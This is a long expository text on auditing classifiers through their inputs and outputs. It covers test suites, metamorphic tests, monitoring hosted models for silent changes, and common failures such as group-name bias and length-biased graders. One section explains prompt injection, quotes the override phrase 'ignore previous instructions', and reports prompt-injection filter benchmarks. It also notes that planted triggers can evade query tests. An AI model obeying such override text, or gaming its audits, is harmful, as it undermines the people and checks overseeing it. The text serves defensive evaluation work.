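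McNemar's test on the 24 corrections and 15 negative flips gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the rise in accuracy could easily be chance. It is much clearer that the rule moves stories from Sports to Business in both groups. Whether that shift is worthwhile depends on which mistake is worse for the service.

The auditor should repeat these counts on fresh stories, both now, because whoever wrote the rule had seen the original 2,000, and after any retraining. If a retrained classifier misfiled 12 of 100 fresh stories from the slice, the 95% interval for its error rate on the slice would be 7% to 20%. That would be a large improvement on 60%, but it could still mean up to 200 misfiled stories in a month like the one sampled.

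### Test suites and CheckList

A fresh sample takes hours to label, so auditors also run a fixed test suite on every version. Many suites follow the plan of CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known labels. "Rovers sold bonds on Monday to pay for a new stadium" should get Business, and "Rovers beat Wanderers 2–1" should get Sports. A template can produce hundreds of variants by combining clubs with financial events.
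- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction. The earlier edit tests, such as replacing "Rovers" with "Corbell Estates", can go straight into the suite.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, if at all. If the auditor adds a sentence about interest rates to the story about bonds, its Sports score shouldn't rise.

The last two types can use unlabelled stories, because they compare two predictions. But an invariance test can't detect an error that the classifier makes on both versions of a story. If the classifier files the bond story under Sports whether the club is Rovers or Wanderers, swapping the names won't change the prediction, and the test will pass. A suite therefore also needs tests with known labels.

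Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. They ran the tests in November 2019, so the failure rates are now only of historical interest:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with clear praise or criticism | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
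| Expected a bad flight, "but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add an insult; score shouldn't become more positive | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The changes had to be more than trivial to count as failures. In the directional test, for example, the score had to rise by more than 0.1.

A failure rate of 100% on variations of one kind of sentence can't replace an estimate from a random sample, because customers may seldom write such sentences. Results from ordinary test data can also mislead. BERT and RoBERTa got 91.5% and 93.9% right on film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet both failed many of the simple negation tests.

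Microsoft's team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many previously unknown faults, some in areas such as negation that it already had special tests for. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of language abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, although there were only six people in each group.

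Passing a test suite is weak evidence about anything the suite doesn't cover. The commercial models all passed simple fairness tests, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this does not make them fair. Even within the slice tested, a classifier that passes all of 100 randomly chosen tests could have an error rate of about 3%.

### Tests written by language models

Software engineers use the term "metamorphic tests" for tests that compare related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 kinds of metamorphic test from earlier papers and used software to run 36 of them on three language models. The average failure rate was 18% over about 560,000 runs, but when they checked 937 failures by hand, only around 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that the share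 of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the test and the task. Because false alarms can be this common, someone has to read a sample of the failures before reporting any rate.

General-purpose edits may also miss the fault that matters. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) uses synonyms, typing errors, changes in word order and negation, none of which would replace a football club with a property company.

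Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, test a more targeted method on several datasets, including AG News. They first estimate which words most influence a prediction. A language model then removes or weakens the most influential word, or inserts a misleading word taken from texts that the classifier got wrong. Across the study, this produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler edits and showed that some models relied too heavily on names. Some of the methods for ranking words need access to the classifier's internals, but one only masks words and records how the prediction changes, so an outside auditor could use it.

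A filter then checks that the original and edited texts each follow from the other, and that the edit hasn't made the text much less natural. People judged that the original label was still correct after most of the accepted edits. But one of the published examples changes "fresh" to "fresh, albeit terrible" in a positive film review, which arguably makes the review negative.

The filter would probably be too strict for the news audit. It would reject the most useful edit in the suite, because "Corbell Estates will sell bonds" doesn't follow from "Rovers will sell bonds". The auditor needs edits that leave the correct label unchanged, even if they change the facts.

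Language models can also write minimum functionality tests. *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024) used Llama 2 to turn long customer reviews into short test sentences. If the instructions included an example with the opposite label, the new sentences could shift towards that label. An auditor who wants tests about club finance should therefore use a Business story as the example and have a person label the results using the written rule.

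### When a hosted model changes

A vendor may replace a model without telling its customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 hosted language models from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and counted only large, unusual shifts.

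The monitoring found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 models, and nine were in the 14 models from Fireworks, another provider. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these two said it makes changes regularly.

The method costs about $0.14 a year per model, but it doesn't show whether a change matters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes ranging from further training to different processors. A news service could do something similar by resubmitting the same 50 stories every day. If the scores shift by more than their usual variation, the service should run the full test suite.

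An update can cause new errors even when it improves average accuracy. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five versions of GPT-3.5 on classifying comments as toxic or not, and treated each pair of versions as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. One update raised accuracy by 7.7 points but got 1.8% of the previously correct predictions wrong.

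On discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the new errors affected toxic comments, which made up only 42.5% of the data. The errors also extended beyond doubtful cases, since in 63.8% of them the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should test each slice of the data against a limit, because single predictions change too often and overall accuracy can hide problems within a slice.

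Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of negative flips in more recent models, so that a service could send risky inputs to a person or back to the old version. The model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions, the task most like classification, but no sign worked best for every update. A service can send inputs back only if it still has the old version, and customers of a hosted model often don't have it.

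Chishti and colleagues propose a gate that blocks a new version until it meets a separate limit for each type of risk. Their trial used only 25 prompts, and they chose the limits by intuition. In one case, code from the same model passed a test one day and failed it the next. They suspect a hidden change, but they also saw results vary between identical runs, so the difference may have been due to chance.

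An auditor can set limits more carefully. Before any repair, the news classifier labelled 6 of 400 Sports stories as Business. If the gate blocked any version that labelled more than 12 of 400 fresh Sports stories as Business, it would block an unchanged classifier less than 1% of the time. It would block one whose error rate had risen to 21 in 400, as with the routing rule, about 98% of the time.

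The service should test each new version both with and without its own routing rule. If the vendor has repaired the fault, the rule has nothing left to correct, but it could still move about 300 sports stories a month to Business.

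## The failures that such audits usually find

The news classifier and its fault are invented, but audits of real classifiers have found many similar faults. Six kinds come up repeatedly, in systems as different as comment filters and X-ray readers. However, nobody has counted how often each kind occurs, and researchers tend to publish the faults they set out to look for.

### Suspicious words in harmless text

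Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to block prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts instructions into the text that the model reads. Many attacks contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A filter trained on these attacks can learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and then block a programmer's question about whether to ignore a code warning.

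Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this, using only harmless sentences so that every block is an error. They first chose words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless requests. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed the irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three suspicious words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

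| Filter | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret without the other two. ProtectAIv2 passed 86% of other harmless texts but only 57% of those in NotInject, so the suspicious words probably matter. PromptGuard blocked most harmless texts in general, so its result on NotInject is weaker evidence about particular words. LlamaGuard3 passed almost everything, including most of the attacks. A control version of each sentence, with the suspicious word replaced by an ordinary one, would have better distinguished the effect of the word from a general tendency to block harmless text.

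Li and Liu also looked for the words that set off their own filter by submitting every item in the vocabulary by itself. No single word is an attack, so any item that the filter flagged was a suspected cue. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these items, and retrained the filter with them added. The retrained filter passed 87% of NotInject, up from 64%, and caught slightly more attacks. An outside auditor could run the same search on any filter that accepts short inputs.

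However, the same language model wrote both the repair sentences and the test sentences, and a test suite can pass after a repair because its sentences resemble the repair examples. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives evidence of this problem. Its best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31% of another 872 harmless prompts, which were chosen from public collections because they mentioned subjects such as security or instructions to a model. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data almost eliminated the errors on similar prompts written for the test, but left a large share of the errors on the public prompts.

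Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one training run, 32% of the harmless but suspicious-looking test prompts had attack scores of 0.9 or more, and 63% had scores of 0.1 or less, with few in between. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so a typical user would probably encounter fewer errors.

Newer safety filters do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two of them. For a third, Granite, false alarms rose from 1.8% on prompts with one suspicious word to 10.6% on prompts with three, which is fairly good evidence that the words affect its decisions. But these filters look for harmful requests in general, as LlamaGuard3 does, so their results don't show that specialised injection detectors have improved. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026)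 reports a 4% false-alarm rate for its own filter on another set of harmless prompts, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test.

The false alarms are still worth reading. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a hand check of another filter's errors. Some were false alarms on harmless or figurative uses of words such as "charge" and "punish". In a notable share of the other false alarms, the reference label was debatable and the filter's decision was defensible.

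### Group names and veiled abuse

Online abuse often names the group it attacks. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found that 85% of the sentences in one dataset that contained neutral words for minority groups were labelled hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. It will then tend to flag harmless comments that mention the group and miss abuse that uses indirect language.

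Dixon and colleagues had identified the first half of this problem by 2018, when they tested classifiers on template sentences that contained different identity terms. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the idea in *HateCheck*, a suite of 29 tests modelled on CheckList. They chose the tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers kept the 3,728 sentences that had clear labels.

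They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021. They also trained BERT on about 25,000 labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100.0% | 4.5% | 87.2% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100.0% | 20.6% |
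| Positive statement naming a group | Harmless | 54.0% | 100.0% | 21.7% |
| Hateful statement with a negation, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% | 26.6% |
| All hateful sentences | Hateful | 89.5% | 9.0% | 75.5% |

BERT flagged nearly four in five neutral statements that named a group. SiftNinja flagged none, but only because it flagged very little overall. Perspective handled neutral statements much better than BERT did, and its main weakness was sentences that reject or condemn hate. An auditor who tested only neutral statements would have ranked SiftNinja first.

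Perspective got about 80% of the sentences right for each of the seven groups in the suite, but this doesn't prove that it treats them equally. If one group's name raised the score, Perspective would get more of the hateful sentences about that group right and more of the harmless ones wrong, so its accuracy for that group might not change. The suite also contains no matching sentences about majority groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten other languages.

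Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. They first measured errors on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Two of these show the contrast between open and veiled abuse:

| Service | Open abuse: harmless texts flagged | Open abuse: hate missed | Veiled abuse: harmless texts flagged | Veiled abuse: hate missed |
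|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All five missed more of the veiled abuse. OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% is doubtful, because its published accuracy on the same data, 70.3%, would imply that it missed about 54%. Perspective's miss rate of 75.4% is partly due to the threshold. Its AUC on these texts was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also raised more false alarms.

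To find out whether group names cause the errors, the second experiment was an edit test. Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority groups, in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 real ones, and compared the hate scores:

difference = score with majority term − score with minority term

A negative difference means the minority term raised the score. The average was −0.24 for "gay", but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and terms for Latin American people often lowered the score. The paper's summary gives "black" as an example of a word the services rely on, although the swaps suggest "gay" would have been a better example.

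Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" made little difference, which ruled out that word as the explanation. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may be responsible, and editing those words too could test this.

Finally, they used SHAP, which, like LIME, estimates how much each word contributes to a score. Group names were often among the strongest words in harmless texts that the services had flagged, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences containing a group's name made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the coded false alarms, so this fault was common but far from the only one. The two readers also thought that 2% to 13% of each service's false alarms really were hateful.

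### Simple English that looks machine-written

Some detectors of AI-written text rely on perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each word of a text from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. People who write in a second language may also use common words and simple sentences, so a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing may flag their work too.

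*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written by people. Of these, 91 were written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and came from a Chinese educational forum. The other 88 were by American schoolchildren aged about 13. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

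The two sets differ in more than the writers' first language, including their age and the essay questions. So the researchers had ChatGPT change the wording in both directions:

| Essays | Flagged before | Flagged after | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% | More like a native speaker's |
| American | 5.2% | 56.7% | Simpler, like a non-native speaker's |

The first row is strong evidence. ChatGPT's involvement should have made the essays look more machine-written, but the detectors flagged far fewer of them. The second row is weaker, because a detector could flag the text simply because ChatGPT had written part of it. A control edit, in which ChatGPT rewrote the essays without simplifying them, would have helped.

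The same weakness made the detectors easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 university application essays and then revise them in more literary language. The detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, an old language model, and Liang and colleagues caution that other detectors might behave differently. The 61% therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of a detector sold today. The design is still useful because anyone with essays of known authorship can repeat it on a current product.

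### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A classifier can also learn to recognise where an input came from. Pneumonia is more common among patients X-rayed at some hospitals than at others, and images from different hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease. A model trained on images from several hospitals can therefore improve its predictions by recognising the hospital.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with pneumonia in 300 at the first and 10 at the second. A model gives every X-ray from the first hospital a score of 0.30 and every one from the second a score of 0.01. If each tie between a sick and a healthy patient counts as half, its AUC is:

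(300 × 990 + ½ × (300 × 700 + 10 × 990)) ÷ (310 × 1,690) = 0.78

This looks like a moderately useful model, but within either hospital its AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) tested for this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The researchers trained models to detect pneumonia on images from one or two sources, then compared their performance on new images from the same source and from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. Models could also identify the hospital and department where an X-ray was taken with extremely high accuracy.

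The drop by itself doesn't show that a model used the hospital as a shortcut. Outside hospitals may have different patients or equipment, or may diagnose pneumonia differently. A model can recognise the hospital from the image, but that doesn't show that a pneumonia model depends on this information. The study reports that the models adjusted their predictions to the hospital, which is more direct evidence. An auditor could check this from scores alone by comparing healthy patients' average scores across hospitals.

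A follow-up study tried to remove the influence of one such trace, the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back rather than from back to front, so the view is linked with illness without being a sign of pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a model whose predictions did not depend on the view. The model performed better than an ordinary one on images from outside hospitals, which suggests that the view had been one of the misleading cues. Researchers were still studying such traces in 2026, as Liu and colleagues' planted link with tubes and other devices shows.

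### Longer and tidier answers

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers. A grader that chooses the better of two answers is a classifier with two labels, and its choice may depend on the answers' length or layout as well as their content.

One likely source of the length bias is the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are overrepresented among the answers people prefer in the datasets used to train reward models. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so length is partly a genuine cue, but it misleads the grader when the extra words add nothing.

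*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a definition that suits an edit test. Let x be a question with an answer, T(x) the same input after a change that preserves the answer's facts and logic, and s the grader's score. An unbiased grader satisfies

average of s(T(x)) = average of s(x)

For example, T might add a few phrases such as "let us now turn to the next step". If the average score rises by more than chance would explain, the grader is rewarding length.

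*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harder test, using 500 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. A language model reformatted the wrong answers to look professional, with typeset equations and labelled steps, and the right ones as plain text. The researchers randomised the order of the answers because graders can also favour an answer for its position.

A wrong choice in this test may only mean that the grader could not do the mathematics. If it chooses the wrong answer in 150 of the 500 pairs, but also does so in 100 of them when both answers are in plain text, the layout accounts for a net increase of only 50 wrong choices, or 10 percentage points. An auditor should therefore run the plain pairs as well, and check that the rewriting hasn't removed any steps from the right answers.

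The size of the effect seems to vary a lot. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested graders on 1,000 examples, with and without a reasoning mode. The graders were more robust to every bias tested, including length, when they reasoned before deciding.

Penalising length is a crude repair. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also made them less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on questions where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also warns that correcting for one misleading feature can shift the problem to another, such as layout, so an auditor should retest the other features after a repair.

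### Words that have changed since training

New words appear and old ones change meaning after developers train a classifier. The New York Times classifier had never seen "BLM". A familiar word can also change from good to bad. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites 2018 research that found such shifts make older sentiment classifiers less accurate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, "positive" often appeared in reports of infection, and a classifier trained on earlier posts might have counted it as good news.

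The usual way of testing a classifier hides this problem. As *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) explains, developers commonly split their data at random into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same period and contain the same vocabulary. Training on older texts and testing on newer ones gives a more realistic result.

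*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) measured the accuracy of existing sentiment models on 12,279 labelled social media posts. The largest falls in accuracy were 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about elections. Both the subjects and the vocabulary of the posts changed, so these figures don't show how much of the loss particular words caused.

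An auditor can get closer to an answer by splitting the recent posts. Suppose that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, and that a fifth of the recent posts contain words that were rare or had another meaning before. The classifier gets 50% of those right and 87.5% of the rest:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%

If the classifier had done equally well on both groups, its accuracy would have been 87.5%, so the changed words could explain at most 7.5 of the 10 points. They may explain less, since posts with new words may be harder to classify for other reasons. The next step is an edit test, with control edits, that replaces each new expression with an older one, for example by changing "tested positive for COVID-19" to "caught COVID-19".

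*HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. According to *Hatevolution* (2025), such studies mostly used BERT or older kinds of models, so their figures may not apply to current language models. Fixed test suites don't solve the problem, because their own vocabulary becomes dated. Röttger and colleagues list this as a limitation of their test suite, HateCheck.

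### Which evidence reveals each kind

Some of these failures are visible in the logs of a working system if someone has added reference labels. Others become clear only when the auditor writes new inputs or obtains data from another source.

| Failure | What ordinary logs can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious words | Harmless inputs that the filter blocked | The same sentences with and without the word |
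| Group names and veiled abuse | Both kinds of error, if reviewers also read comments that passed | The same sentences with different group names |
| Simple English | Which writers the detector flags most | Essays of known authorship |
| Hospital traces | Little, if all the images come from one hospital | Images from other hospitals |
| Length and layout | Longer or tidier answers winning more often | The same answers in different lengths and layouts |
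| Changed vocabulary | Errors increasing over time | Recent labels, and edits that replace the new words |

Reliance on suspicious words and group names is the failure most similar to the club fault. Reviewers can notice the resulting errors in a random sample, and an edit test can then identify the cause. But many services review only the comments their filter has flagged. Their reviewers will find harmless comments that were flagged for mentioning a group, but none of the veiled abuse that the filter let through.

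To test whether a grader favours answers for their length or layout, an auditor needs invented inputs almost from the start. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time in a log, the grader may be biased, or the longer answers may have been better. Only comparisons between answers with the same content but different length or layout can distinguish these explanations.

The main difficulty in auditing an AI-text detector is knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each essay. A teacher who rereads a flagged essay usually can't tell, and a second detector may have the same bias as the first. One solution is to use essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because a detector that attributes any of them to ChatGPT is certainly wrong. To test for bias against people writing in a second language, the auditor also needs to know which essays they wrote.

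The reference labels for X-rays may be good, but a shortcut that works in the original hospitals does little harm there. If the logs cover several hospitals, the auditor can calculate the AUC separately for each, which would have exposed the fault immediately in the invented example, but more data from a single hospital won't show how the model performs elsewhere. Detecting problems caused by changed vocabulary requires later data from the same service, which it can collect by labelling a small random sample every month.

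## What inputs and outputs cannot settle

The results of an input-output audit apply only to inputs like the ones the auditor tried. Even for those inputs, the audit cannot settle some questions, such as which of two cues the model uses when they always occur together, or whether using a cue is a fault.

### Inputs that nobody tried

The estimate of 600 misfiled stories a month comes from one month's logs, so it is a reasonable guide to similar months but not to stories in another language or about a sport that was out of season that month. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

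The exception is a model with so few possible inputs that the auditor can try them all. A loan model that uses ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs. A ten-word headline drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possible versions, although most of them are nonsense.

Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion by treating an audit as a statistical test. To infer anything about a classifier from a list of inputs and outputs, the auditor has to assume something about where the inputs came from. An auditor who uses a random sample assumes that future stories will resemble the logged ones. Edit tests give less basis for generalizing, because the auditor chose the replacement names, and other names might not have changed the classifier's output for 21 of the 30 stories.

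A news service that only wants to know how many stories it misfiles doesn't need a guarantee covering every possible input. Cen and Alur agree that wider access allows deeper audits, but they think it is worth finding out how much an auditor can establish with queries alone, because companies control access tightly.

This defence assumes that nobody is working against the auditor. Query testing can miss a rare, deliberately planted trigger, and *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that methods with access to a model's weights can often detect what queries miss. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test inputs can change the outputs for those inputs without fixing the fault. Each audit should therefore include some stories that the vendor has never seen.

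### Cues that always occur together

Suppose that every logged business story that names a club also names a stadium, and that the classifier labels all of them Sports. At least four rules would explain this, and no quantity of logs can separate them. Two edits can:

| Rule the classifier might follow | Original story | Club's name replaced | Stadium's name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports if the story names a club | Sports | Business | Sports |
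| Sports if it names a stadium | Sports | Sports | Business |
| Sports if it names either | Sports | Sports | Sports |
| Sports only if it names both | Sports | Business | Business |

Each rule gives a different row, so an auditor who can submit edited stories can tell which of the four fits.

Some cues are harder to separate. An auditor might want to know whether the classifier responds to a story being about a sports club or only to the vocabulary of such stories. Testing this properly would require a story about a hospital that keeps every sporting word, which would be too absurd for a reliable edit test.

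### Influence through other words

A classifier can also depend on a property without using the word that names it. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) give the example of a lender that leaves race out of its decisions but uses the applicant's postcode. In a segregated city the postcode reveals a lot about race, so race still affects who gets a loan. A test that altered only the race entry would show no effect.

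The same thing can happen with a club's name. Take the sentence "Rovers will sell bonds to rebuild Mill Lane, manager Tom Hale said", in which the stadium and the manager are also invented. The Sports scores might be as follows:

| Names replaced | Sports score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Club | 0.85 |
| Stadium and manager | 0.80 |
| Club, stadium and manager | 0.20 |

The score falls by 0.70 when "Rovers", "Mill Lane" and "Tom Hale" are all replaced. An auditor who replaced only "Rovers" would estimate the effect of the club's name at 0.05, but the other two names would still identify the club.

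To decide when enough has gone, Adler and colleagues ask whether anyone could still predict the removed feature from what remains. They measure this with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in each group. Suppose that an auditor removes the clubs' names from 1,000 business stories, of which 100 are about clubs. Of those 100, 80 still name a stadium or a team manager, as do 18 of the other 900. Someone who guesses "club" whenever one of these names appears will be wrong about 20% of the club stories and 2% of the others:

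balanced error rate = (20% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 11%

Guessing at random would give a balanced error rate of 50%, so the stories still reveal a great deal. The ordinary error rate would be misleading here, because someone who always guessed "not a club" would be wrong only 10% of the time, despite having a balanced error rate of 50%.

Indirect influence is then the loss of accuracy when the feature is no longer predictable:

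indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The alteration has to be as small as possible, or it will remove useful information too. For a numerical feature, the method matches values by rank and moves each matched pair to its midpoint. If three club stories contain 4, 8 and 12 sporting words and three other stories contain 0, 2 and 4, both groups end up with 2, 5 and 8. The count no longer shows which stories were about clubs, but the order within each group stays the same.

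Adler and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with two classes. Feature A was the row number, B was twice that number and C was its negative, so all three carried the same information. They trained a decision tree, which used only A, and compared their method with an earlier one that measures direct influence:

| Feature removed | Predictions unchanged, direct method | Predictions unchanged, indirect method |
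|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |
| Random number | 100% | 96% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% |

Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Changing B alone would not affect the tree's output, while removing all the information B carries would reduce the tree's accuracy to chance. A large indirect influence is therefore no evidence that a model uses the feature itself. In the news audit, a stadium's name could have a large indirect influence on a classifier that uses only the club's name, so an auditor who wants to know which words the classifier uses still needs to edit each one separately.

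The method alters the other features one at a time, so the removed feature may still be predictable from a combination of them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee to remove all of its influence. They tested the method only on tables of data with named columns. For news text, an auditor could approximate it by asking readers to guess which edited stories were originally about clubs, and editing further until the readers do no better than chance. That much editing may remove the borrower, the building and the person quoted from a story, which makes a matched control edit even more important.

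### Different models with the same answers

One classifier might recognise football clubs, while another counts any organisation with "United" or "City" in its name as a sign of Sports. If all the clubs in the tests have such names, the two will respond the same way to every edit, but only the second would misfile a story about the City Water Company. An auditor who thinks of this case can test it, but other rules will always fit the same results.

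Two quite different formulas can describe the same model well, and neither has to match the steps the model uses to compute its scores. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 through queries alone. As part of the audit, it wrote formulas to reproduce the models' scores. These had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for a human analyst's formulas. The average fit was 0.976 for the long formulas and 0.959 for the short ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

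This may not matter to a news service deciding whether to keep using a classifier, since its readers lose the same stories either way. It matters more for repairs and for predicting errors on new kinds of story. Casper and colleagues point out that queries give little guidance on how to fix a fault. The main option is to train the model on the failing examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Queries also can't separate a model from any filters around it, so an outside auditor may blame the classifier for a mistake that the vendor's routing rule causes.

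### What internal access and training data would add

An auditor with a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would move the score most, instead of finding them by trial. Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the chatbot's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal, it probably doesn't do this. An auditor could similarly check the news classifier for any internal trace of whether a story names a club. Finding a trace would be weaker evidence than finding none, because a model can encode a fact without using it to choose the label.

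Training data and development records can show where a fault came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how Facebook's ranking formula once gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Someone observing only the feed would have struggled to work out the exact weight, but anyone with the formula could have read it directly. Records can also show what developers intended, which outputs can't, and much of US law takes intent into account.

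Recent experiments have not shown a large advantage for access to a model's internals, at least in finding planted faults. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra, using a calculation tool, recovered the relationship in all 12 runs with queries alone and all 27 runs with access to the weights. It raised no false alarms on networks without a planted relationship.

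In the stroke study, queries alone were enough to find the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. Each fault was an underestimated risk for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two networks without planted faults, and its formulas fitted about equally well with the weights (0.951) and without them (0.947). They did not test whether the weights helped it to find faults.

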